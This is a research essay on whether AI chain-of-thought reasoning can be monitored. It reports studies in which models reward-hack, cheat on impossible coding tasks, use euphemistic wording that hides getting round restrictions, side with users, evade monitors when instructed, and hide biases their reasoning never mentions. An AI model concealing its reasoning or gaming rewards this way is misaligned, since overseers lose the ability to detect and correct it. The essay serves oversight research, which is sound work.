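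Nobody in Young's experiment asked the models why they had chosen an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) comes closer to comparing asking with reading. After a model had responded, the researchers left the whole exchange in place and asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way or done something "sketchy". They tested o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, with a second model as the monitor. The monitor's judgements improved when it could read the reasoning that the model wrote before answering the follow-up, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Its judgements improved less when it saw only the follow-up answer. OpenAI infers that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users, though it tried only a few wordings and calls the results preliminary.

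In this experiment, the follow-up reasoning came after the decision, so it can't have served as working memory for it, yet it still gave the monitor more information than the follow-up answer did. This is probably because developers train answers to satisfy a reader and put much less direct pressure on the reasoning. If so, reading has two separate advantages over asking. One comes from the architecture, and the other depends on how developers train their models and could disappear if they changed their methods.

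The result seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that Qwen models' explanations for users helped predictors more than their chains of thought did, but the two studies involved different tasks. The predictors needed to know a model's general criteria, which a short answer can state well. OpenAI's monitors were looking for a particular thing the model had done, often one that would look bad to admit.

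### When the answer comes before the reasoning

An overseer who can read a chain of thought still has to know whether it shows a decision in progress. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* tested this on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and a family of smaller models, using multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux consists largely of questions that test recall, and GPQA-Diamond has harder ones that take several steps. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to infer the model's final answer in three ways:

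- A probe, which is a small classifier that they had trained for the purpose, read the answer from the model's activations.
- An inserted prompt forced the model to stop reasoning and answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and guessed which way the first was leaning.

If the probe or the forced answer identifies the model's answer before the reader can, the model's activations contain an answer that the text has not yet revealed. Goodfire calls such text "performative" and measures how performative it is by the difference in accuracy between the probe or forced answer and the reader.

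On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers did well from the start, while the reader lagged behind. The best probe was right 88 percent of the time, averaged over every position in the reasoning. On one history question, the probe was highly confident before the prompt had finished, yet the model then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through the options several times. On the harder questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Larger models also had their answers earlier than smaller ones on the same recall questions, presumably because the questions were easier for them.

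The distinction between necessity and propensity would predict this. A reader can't always tell the two apart from the text, which is a problem in practice. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" were about twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence was low, so they carry some information. But individual moments of doubt did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's reading. So a doctor who saw a model hesitate between two diagnoses couldn't conclude that it had been undecided at that point.

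A successful probe shows that the answer can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model has settled on that answer or is using the information. A flexible probe might compute part of the answer itself. The forced answers are a useful check against this because the model produces them, but they show what it would answer if interrupted, which may be a guess that further reasoning would have changed.

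Goodfire also tested stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 68 percent fewer tokens and kept 96.7 percent of its original accuracy. On the hard questions, it wrote 33 percent fewer and lost no accuracy. So the "performative" text occasionally corrected a mistake on the recall questions, and about a third of the text on the hard questions did not improve accuracy. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, where a model can settle on one of four letters. An agent writing software has no such short answer to settle on in advance, so its reasoning might be performative less often.

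### How readable is frontier reasoning now?

For overseers, the omissions matter only as far as they make a monitor miss what it is looking for. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure this. Besides planting influences, they used problems with few possible solutions and checked whether the monitor could find one of those solutions in the reasoning. One was a physics question about the speed of a muon, which experts could solve in only three ways. They also set impossible coding tasks, so a model that passed the tests must have cheated.

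The main score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. If it catches 90 percent of the cheating and clears 80 percent of the honest work, it scores 0.72. Deciding by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. Unlike simple accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another, so Guan and colleagues can use it to compare models.

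Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answer, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly monitorable, but the comparison included only three from outside OpenAI, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because other leading companies supplied summaries instead of the full reasoning. The failures fit the necessity argument quite well. In one set of tasks, success was impossible because tools or information were missing, and a model misbehaved if it claimed to have succeeded. Such a lie takes no planning, and monitors missed some cases. In the other tests of bad behaviour, the only misses Guan and colleagues found seemed to come from mistaken labels. OpenAI also reports very low scores on a test in which models judged whether the narrator of an anecdote had behaved badly.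 The models tended to side with the user, a bias that also needs no reasoning.

Chance had distorted some of the scores for planted influences. With 30 runs per condition, a hint will appear to have a positive effect on about half of the questions where it has none. Guan and colleagues now select questions using 60 percent of the runs and calculate the score from the rest. With this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be an artefact.

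In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported a fall that it does consider real. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under ordinary conditions, when nobody encouraged the model to evade its monitors, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that saw the actions as well as the reasoning also did worse with Astra than with Sol.

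Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely disappeared on three of the tests, including the impossible coding tasks, but remained on two others. In one of these two, the researchers added the patient's own opinion to a medical case, and Astra's diagnoses shifted towards it while its reasoning gave a seemingly independent argument. Some of Astra's wording had also become more euphemistic. On an impossible coding task, Sol's reasoning described getting round a restriction, while Astra's tended to describe ordinary code organisation.

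Astra's final answers in the medical test, on the other hand, cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. The visible answer became better evidence while the reasoning became worse, the reverse of what Young found in most open-weight models. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning always reveals more than its final answer.

OpenAI attributes the decline to a reduced tendency and need to put reasoning into words. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater capability explains all of it. The drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest, and the commentary finds it concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. The comparison at equal length supports OpenAI's explanation on several tests, but it can't explain why Astra writes less. OpenAI also found that Astra has much more control over the form of its reasoning and can sometimes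 evade monitors when told to. This control is only a warning sign, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the kind of control and the test.

The architecture may be changing as well. The limit of *L* steps assumes that a model runs each layer once per token, but according to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run some layers repeatedly. If a model ran every layer four times, it could perform about 4*L* steps before writing anything. OpenAI says the design is not responsible for Astra's greater control over its text. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried mainly that other companies would follow and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

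OpenAI reassures readers that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But a monitor assigned those flags, and OpenAI's results suggest that monitors catch less of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, so the true difference could be smaller. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises this objection to several of the alignment results that rely on the model's reasoning, but not to those that rely only on its behaviour.

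### A half step or a larger one

Some influences don't appear in the chain of thought even when the model needs it to solve the task, as with the patient's sex in the diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues. The idea of working memory suggests why. A model has to write down intermediate results because later passes can't use them otherwise. But the patient's sex is already in the prompt, available to every pass, so the model doesn't need to write it down. The same is true of a planted hint or a patient's opinion, and a preference stored in the weights is also available to every pass.

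Bau's "half step" is about right for questions about influences of this kind. A chain of thought may reveal more than a direct question would, since models' reasoning often includes things that their answers leave out, but nothing in the computation requires it to. Reading the chain of thought helps much more when an overseer wants to know how a model reached a result through many dependent stages, or whether it is carrying out a plan too long to fit in one forward pass. In those cases the model has to put some of its working into the text, where a monitor has a real chance of noticing it.

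A developer can test whether a model needs its chain of thought by running the same task with written reasoning switched off. If the model still succeeds, it didn't need the chain of thought, and finding no problems there is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When OpenAI ran this test on Astra, the model could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI has no current plans to offer the setting to customers, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

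## First gap: computation that never becomes words

Bau's first worry was that models compute far more than they put into words. As a rough illustration, a hypothetical model might have activations of 4,096 16-bit numbers and pick each token from a vocabulary of 131,072. Each activation would take up 65,536 bits, but each token would give a reader at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Much of an activation is probably redundant, and attention lets later passes use some of it even though it never appears in the text.

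Each layer of the network does many calculations at once and builds on the results of the layers below it. Someone reading the model's output can therefore miss both incidental factors and whole steps in its reasoning.

### A small example

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, includes a task that clearly shows an unwritten step. The model sees two tables, one that gives a number for each of several Greek letters and one that gives a colour for each of several numbers. It then receives two letters and must answer with a colour.

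Suppose α is 14, β is 9, and the second table pairs 5 with green. The model can look up both letters at the same time. It subtracts the smaller number from the larger to get 5, then looks up 5 and answers "green". The answer depends on the 5, which the model never writes down. The instructions don't mention subtraction, so the model has to learn that step from examples. It can't memorise the answers, because the researchers generate new tables for every question.

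### Can a model report steps it never wrote?

The researchers trained two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer without any written working. They used four tasks:

- Increased Sort, in which the model puts four to eight numbers in ascending order. This was the easy case.
- Subtracted Table Lookup, the task with the letters and colours.
- Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a 4×4 board. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time and can capture only from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a chequerboard pattern.
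- Chess puzzles, in which the model gives only the first move of the solution.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model to justify it. For every task except chess, they also asked it for the rules in a separate conversation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies against the real rules.

The models became more accurate on all four tasks during training, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. They made up reasons instead. For example, one claimed that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot, which isn't a rule of the game. The models could explain sorting, though not reliably, and sometimes described an alphabetical order. Even their correct explanations of sorting prove little, because they could see the sorted list and ascending order is the obvious guess.

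In a variant of the table task, the researchers trained the models to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. The models often stated this rule correctly, but they had guessed addition about as often before training. A test of self-explanation needs this kind of baseline to avoid mistaking lucky guesses for self-knowledge.

The failures also need careful interpretation. Long training on chess damaged the models' ability to discuss it coherently, so their bad explanations may not show a specific inability to report reasoning. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, few enough that a model could have memorized the best moves and had no rule to report. The table task is better evidence because new tables rule out memorization, and the study's general conclusion that models could not give a correct reason also covers this task.

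The researchers also let the models write freely before moving in Hot Square Capture and used reinforcement learning to improve their play, expecting coherent reasoning to develop. Both models learned to play well, but their reasoning about the rules stayed incoherent or illegible, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules. So the models did not write down their method even though they had room to.

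Readers of the study disputed how far it generalises. One objected that it covered two small models with no training in reasoning, then withdrew part of the objection after learning that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which made the result more surprising to them. Another still expected larger and newer models to do better, especially on tasks they hadn't been trained on directly. The researchers warn that their models learned the tasks very narrowly. After learning to sort a list, for example, a model often did worse at inserting a new number in the right place. Such narrow skills may be unusually hard to describe. The addition case suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models with narrow training, but nobody has shown how often it arises in frontier models doing ordinary work.

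### Early layers and late layers

In other experiments, models could report what they had learned. In Mounk and Bau's conversation, Bau described one by his doctoral student David Atkinson, who trains models on the choices of an invented person buying ice cream. The cones differ in five or six ways, such as flavour and size. After about a hundred examples, a large model can rate how much the person values each feature, giving perhaps 99 out of 100 to one and a negative score to another. The model was trained only on choices, not ratings, so it must have turned the examples into something like a rule that it can state.

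Atkinson then asked why some models can do this and others can't. Bau said it seems to depend on where the knowledge is stored. The model can report the preferences when training stores them in early enough layers, but not when it stores them too close to the last layer. Bau compared a model that can't report them to a person who jumps into the street and has no idea why.

The cause may be the same shortage of layers that makes it hard for a model to describe results it computes in late layers. A preference stored near the last layer can still raise the score of one cone over another, but few layers remain to turn it into a rating. The preference could therefore affect what a model does even if the model, however honest, can't describe it.

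Bau called the work ongoing and very preliminary, and gave no figures. The work also concerns a handful of preferences, which are simpler to report than a procedure with several steps. The verbalisation study didn't control which layers stored the rule for subtraction, so it can't show whether storing it in late layers caused the failure.

### How many steps can a model hide?

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much sequential computation a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could interpret. In an ordinary model that writes its reasoning as text, each token interrupts the path, so the depth is that of a single forward pass, however long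 the model reasons.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a specific count. For a standard model, their formula is approximately:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in each activation, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network spends most of its time adding long lists of numbers, and it can add them in pairs. Eight numbers take three rounds of addition, and 4,096 take twelve.

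With 50 layers and an input of 131,072 tokens, the invented model from the start of this section has a depth of 50 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,100 operations. Doubling the size of its activations raises that only to 4,300, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 8,200. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper.

This is roughly what has happened so far. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly over the past few years, except for the recent Kimi K3. They found that no open-weight model that reasons in text was more than 17,000 operations deep, and they would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep.

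The absolute numbers depend heavily on what counts as one operation. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay on OpenAI's model, cites an estimate by Fabien Roger that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 sequential operations. The formula above gives about 8,000 for a model of GPT-3's size. Figures are therefore comparable only when the same method produced them.

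The measure also doesn't account for whether people can read the text. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it from material that people can understand, and if developers haven't since turned it into a code for something else. A chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable. They accept this because their definition lets a company calculate the depth before it trains the model, but low depth therefore doesn't guarantee useful text.

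### More reasoning at the same depth

A model's depth limits how many steps it can perform in one pass, but a better model can make more use of the same depth, so what models can do without words can grow faster than their depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in a single pass, which increases the amount of unwritten reasoning without adding layers. According to the business site Inc. Russia, OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that they could increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail.

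Some tasks also need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. The earlier puzzle with 200 clues would take at least 200 layers if the model followed the clues one at a time. But suppose that all the clues are in the prompt, and each one points to a clue earlier in the text. In the first round, the model can work out in parallel, for every clue, which clue lies two steps along the chain. In the second round, it can combine those results to find the clue four steps along, and each further round doubles the distance. Eight rounds cover 256 steps, so a fifty-layer model could in principle finish the puzzle without writing anything, though training might not find this shortcut.

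The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving raised a similar concern after presenting the depth argument to specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of how many steps a computation needs. According to the essay on Astra's architecture, they told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to be of much use. But Sheffield and colleagues note that complexity theorists don't expect a general method for replacing sequential steps with a modest amount of parallel work. Some long computations probably can't be shortened this way, and a model would still have to write part of those down. However, an overseer can't assume that a harmful plan would require such a computation.

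### Designs that reason in activations

A standard model has to turn its result into a token before it can start again at the first layer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls this a bottleneck, because the model must compress a subtle intermediate result into a word and then rebuild it from that word. Some researchers have built models that avoid the bottleneck by sending activations directly back to the first layer. People often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese", because it happens in the activations and leaves no text to read.

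COCONUT, a design from Meta, works this way. If the invented fifty-layer model wrote 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, its opaque depth would still be 4,100. If it took 1,000 steps in COCONUT's manner, the depth would be about 4.1 million. Sheffield and colleagues assess several other designs:

| Design | What the model carries forward | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | A token of ordinary text | One forward pass |
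| Looped model | Activations, for a set number of loops, then a token | One pass × number of loops |
| COCONUT | Activations | One pass × number of reasoning steps |
| Abstract chain of thought | New tokens with no human meaning | One pass × number of reasoning steps |
| Mixed tokens | A blend of several possible next words | One pass × number of reasoning steps |
| Opaque memory | Stored activations that it reads again later | Grows with the longest chain of memories |

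Depth can overstate how much an overseer loses, because people may be able to interpret some of the activations. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth of a Google DeepMind model that drafts text and revises it repeatedly, passing activations as well as words from one revision to the next. If nobody can interpret what passes between revisions, the model's depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the corresponding standard model's depth of 21,235. If people can interpret it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the standard model's. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such interpretation can fully replace written reasoning, and expect it to work less well as models grow.

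Developers have had a practical reason to keep using text. Models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people reasoning in words but none of reasoning in activations. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers can't yet train a model to loop without limit until it solves a problem, though they would presumably adopt the method if it worked.

### What is known about Astra

The looped model is the only one of these designs reported to have been used in a frontier system. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved Astra's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development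 for AI security/safety to date".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten explains that this is partly reassuring because running a layer again allows about as many hidden steps as adding an ordinary layer, and developers have been adding layers for years. Astra still writes a token after a limited number of loops. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it carries a whole chain of reasoning in activations, as COCONUT does.

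Still, a factor of two isn't trivial. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the rate open-weight models have deepened, even a doubling would take years. The researchers think greater depth may have contributed substantially to the decline in Astra's monitorability, although they call the cause unclear.

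OpenAI's position on this is unclear. Pachocki said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. But Inc. Russia's account of the company's later study lists architecture as one of the causes, along with greater capability, training methods and the wish to save computing power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* adds that three of OpenAI's safety researchers, whom the company has since dismissed for reasons they dispute, had worried that its models might gain new ways to hide their thinking.

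Greenblatt is more concerned that the number of loops could rise later. Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI had set the number low for now and could easily raise it. Adding ordinary layers makes a model slower and more expensive to train, whereas a developer can train a looped model with few loops and run it with more. Huginn, a small research model, was trained with up to 32 loops in most cases and then ran successfully with 64.

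There is also evidence that using many loops isn't worthwhile. The developers of Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model, found that two passes gave the best trade-off, and that more passes barely helped and made training much slower. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cites this result and considers looping a tiny change to the architecture. A looped layer reuses the same weights, so it gives the model more computation but no additional knowledge. Neither result settles the question for frontier models, because companies haven't published equivalent experiments at that scale.

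### Is the gap growing?

For a fixed task, the amount of reasoning a model has to write out almost certainly shrinks as the model does more steps per pass. On a task with 1,000 sequential steps, a model that does 50 steps per pass needs to write at least 19 tokens of reasoning, and one that does 100 needs at least 9. Real models write far more than this, so a lot of their written reasoning could disappear without breaking any limit on what models can compute.

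Harder tasks, however, raise the minimum amount of text a model must write. If the number of steps in a task grows as fast as the number a model can manage in one pass, that minimum stays the same. Hashim notes that even frontier models can't solve a complex problem in one pass, so a model that works for days on a research problem will probably still have to write a good deal down. An overseer who follows the hardest work models can do may therefore see little change in how much text they need.

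Many of the decisions that overseers care about don't get harder as models improve. A loan application in 2028 will be about as complex as one in 2024. Once a model can weigh the applicant's income, debts and history in a single pass, it no longer has to write any reasoning about them. For such decisions, the gap grows as models do more in one pass, even if their text on difficult problems remains long and informative.

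Developers can partly choose how wide the gap becomes. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which adds up for a company handling millions of requests. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to publish the depth of their models, alongside direct tests of monitorability. Outsiders would then at least know when a company had given a model more room to reason without words.

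## Second gap: training that rewards results, not accurate words

A model can write out its reasoning at length and still misdescribe what it is doing. Bau's second worry was that training a model to achieve goals does nothing to prevent this. The formula behind this kind of training shows the reason for this worry and its limits.

### What the reward depends on

Suppose a model receives a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *c* and then gives an answer *a*. Let π(*c* | *x*) be the probability that it writes that reasoning, and π(*a* | *x*, *c*) the probability that it then gives that answer. A checker awards the answer a reward *R*(*a*), perhaps 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over many prompts and attempts:

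*J* = E[*R*(*a*)]

E stands for the average over everything the model might write. The gradient, ∇*J*, is the direction in which to move the weights so that *J* rises fastest. The probability of a whole attempt is π(*c* | *x*) × π(*a* | *x*, *c*), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient has one part for the reasoning and one for the answer:

∇*J* = E[*R*(*a*) × (∇ log π(*c* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *c*))]

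The same number, *R*(*a*), multiplies both parts. In practice, developers usually compare each attempt with others at the same prompt. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) had their models make eight attempts at a time and subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so every token in the right attempts gets a weight of 0.75 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. The tokens in a false sentence in a right attempt therefore get the same weight as those in the step that solved the problem.

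The formula does not compare *c* with the activations that produced *a*. The reasoning affects the reward only through the answers that tend to follow it. If *V*(*c*) is the average reward of those answers, training reinforces two pieces of reasoning with the same *V* equally on average, even if one is accurate and the other is not.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the problem as one of reuse. Training shapes a model's reasoning to produce outputs that earn a high reward, but a monitor later uses that reasoning to predict how the model will behave. Training does nothing to preserve distinctions that matter only to the monitor. However, leaving the reasoning unscored also helps overseers, because it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may contain things that developers explicitly reward outputs for not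 displaying, such as an intention to misbehave.

### Two lenders with the same score

Suppose two models are trained to decide loan applications, and each earns a reward of 1 whenever its decision matches what the applicant went on to do. Both are biased against women. They make identical decisions and are right in 80 cases out of 100. When the applicant is a woman, the first model writes in its reasoning that it is counting her sex against her, while the second writes only about her income and debts. The average reward, *J*, is 0.8 for both, so a developer who looks only at the reward has no reason to prefer either, and more training of the same kind won't make the second model disclose its bias.

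The same holds inside a single model that writes the candid version with probability *p* and the other version the rest of the time. The push towards candour is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂)

where *V*₁ is the average reward after candid reasoning and *V*₂ the average after the other kind. When the two are equal, the push is zero. Luck will still move *p* around, because some batches happen to contain more successful attempts of one kind, and nothing will pull it back.

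A tie is also easy to break. Suppose the developer deducts 0.001 points per reasoning token to save computing power, and the admission makes the candid version 20 tokens longer. *V*₁ is then 0.02 lower than *V*₂, so training gradually removes the admission. *Monitorability Is Trainable* warns that training for short reasoning that suffices for the task can discard information monitors need. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* adds that the pressure is commercial, since companies pay for every token and users wait for it.

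All of this assumes that the model can use the applicant's sex without writing about it. If it couldn't, deleting the sentence would change its decisions, and the reward would affect the sentence as it does a written step in long division. So an outcome reward favours accurate intermediate results when the model has to write them down to get the answer right, but not accurate statements about what the model was trying to do or which facts in the prompt influenced it.

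### Reasoning under a faulty reward

Whether real training produces the second kind of lender is an empirical question. One possible test is a task with a loophole, where the reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports experiments on Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. There were three main tasks:

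- In Python exercises, the model saw two tests, and passing them earned the reward. A third, hidden test showed whether the code solved the problem or only fitted the two visible tests.
- In hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number.
- In a translation task, the model had to restate theorems in the formal language Lean. It earned the reward for any statement that compiled, including trivial ones that had nothing to do with the theorem.

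In one set of runs, the researchers based rewards only on the result, not the reasoning. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, a second model that read the reasoning still became much worse at telling whether the trained models were cheating. The trained models wrote what looked like real work, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

The researchers also estimated how much the reasoning revealed about the answer. For each of 16 attempts at a problem, they compared the probability of the attempt's answer after its own reasoning with the average probability of that answer after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the attempt's own reasoning made its answer four times as likely as the batch's reasoning did on average, and the estimate is the logarithm of 4. If they are equal, the estimate is zero. This measure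 fell too, although on the Lean task it was only loosely related to the monitor's accuracy.

The monitor's falling accuracy and the examples of reasoning are better evidence of concealment than a fall in the estimate, which can happen even when a model conceals nothing. A model that answered −1 to every question, and openly wrote each time that negative numbers pass the checker, would also score zero, because −1 would be equally likely after any of its 16 texts.

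Another model graded the final reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it set out what led to the answer). After training on the task reward alone, legibility was close to perfect on all three tasks, but coverage was 2.13 on mathematics, 0.98 on Lean and 0.81 on Python. An overseer who checked only that the text was readable would have noticed nothing wrong. The paper gives no coverage scores from before training, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall came from the reward.

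The experiments also made cheating likely. The prompt for the mathematics task hinted at negative answers, and the Python models were first trained on examples of code that cheats. The results therefore show how reasoning looks once a model has learned to cheat, but provide little evidence of how often models learn to cheat.

### The same model with the right reward

Yan and Hewitt isolated the effect of the reward more cleanly by training two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a faulty reward. They used three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia) and repeated each run three times. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the prompt, the model's reasoning and a statement of the task's purpose, and judged whether the model was pursuing that purpose.

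The table shows average results for the copies with the faulty reward. The monitor's score is a version of the one Guan and colleagues use. Deciding by coin toss would score at least 0.25.

| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that exploited it | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Compare two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 98% | 0.02 |
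| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 62% | 0.16 |

Copies with the correct reward did these things in 5 percent of cases on average, and nearly all of those cases were failures on the programming problems. The monitor flagged 18 percent of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. In the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

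A more capable monitor made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.09 higher on average than the older GPT-4.1 mini. It also detected no more of the bias towards Gemini, because the reasoning seldom mentioned which company's model had written a response.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for, while training separately teaches them what earns the reward. To test whether the contradiction between prompt and reward was the cause, they removed the word limit from the prompt. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, but gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 0.23 to 0.37 because its reasoning listed more topics to cover, which the monitor treated as a sign of a long answer.

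They also gave the trained models' reasoning to an untrained copy and let it write the output. On the word-limit task, the copy exceeded the limit about as often with reasoning that never mentioned exceeding it as with reasoning that stated this aim outright, which came from models they had trained to disclose it. A long list of topics evidently produces a long answer, whether or not the text says that length is the goal. So these chains of thought affected the output, but a reader still couldn't tell from them what the models had learned to aim for.

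The comparison probably makes oversight look harder than it is. The monitor couldn't see the output, where a simple word count would have revealed every violation of the limit. The reward was also wrong on every example, whereas a frontier developer presumably has faulty rewards on only some tasks. The programming scores also varied widely between repeated runs. But the preference for Gemini is a fair model of the case Bau worries about, in which a system acquires a bias because training rewards it, but has no reason to write about it. A person who saw only one such judgement couldn't easily detect the bias.

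### Drift in wording

When several wordings lead to the same answers, the reward also doesn't favor the one that people can read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

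It is unclear whether the strange text does anything. The paper's author writes in a forum post about the study that accuracy dropped heavily when a model had only the legible parts of its reasoning. Some of that drop could have occurred because models don't normally write reasoning with pieces missing. Across many responses to the same question, illegibility had no real correlation with performance. The author thinks training probably does produce illegible text that means something to the model, but that this text may work no better than legible text. If so, *V* is about equal for the two, and the wording drifted because nothing kept it legible.

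OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a model using odd language in its reasoning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes fragments such as "disclaim disclaim vantage" and notes that the model seems to use "watchers" for human overseers and "fudge" for sabotage. In the LessWrong discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant said that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text, in reply to the suspicion that people share only the oddest examples. The same participant noted that the odd words were more common when the model answered science exam questions than in tests for scheming, which counts against the idea that the model developed them as a code to hide its plans.

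The essay compares this drift with the way human languages change. English became unrecognisable over a thousand years, even though the need for each generation to understand the last slowed the change. A chain of thought only has to be usable by the model that wrote it, so its words may lose the meanings they have for anyone else.

Mounk and Bau discussed an early test of this by Bau's doctoral student Koyena Pal, who moved chains of thought from some models into others. The receiving models tended to follow the stronger models' reasoning and reach similar conclusions, and people found the more effective chains easier to interpret. That would be surprising if the models were using a private language. Bau called the study preliminary, and it measured how the reasoning affected other models' conclusions, not whether it accurately described how the original model reached its own.

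Drift also seems to be reversible. According to the essay, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were each more legible than the last, which suggests that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. Readable wording is the easiest of these properties to restore, because people can see when it is missing. But the Qwen models in the information-theory experiments produced readable wording and still left out what mattered.

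### Habits that spread from the answers

Developers train a model's final answers to make a good impression, and the same weights also produce its reasoning. Bau told Mounk that no model will admit to treating a user differently because of her sex, since models have had so much reinforcement against saying so. He expects this training to affect the internal monologue too.

The gradient could cause this in two ways, even if no one grades the reasoning. The first is through shared weights. An adjustment that makes the model less likely to mention an applicant's sex in an answer may also make it less likely to mention her sex anywhere else. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues, *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, for the concern that the reasoning could become harder to monitor simply because the same model also produces the answer.

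The second route is through *V*. In the lender example, the developer might deduct a full point whenever the final answer mentions sex. If candid reasoning leads to such an answer in 30 of 100 attempts, its average reward is 0.80 − 0.30, or 0.50, while the average after reasoning that isn't candid is still 0.80. Training then discourages candid reasoning, even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

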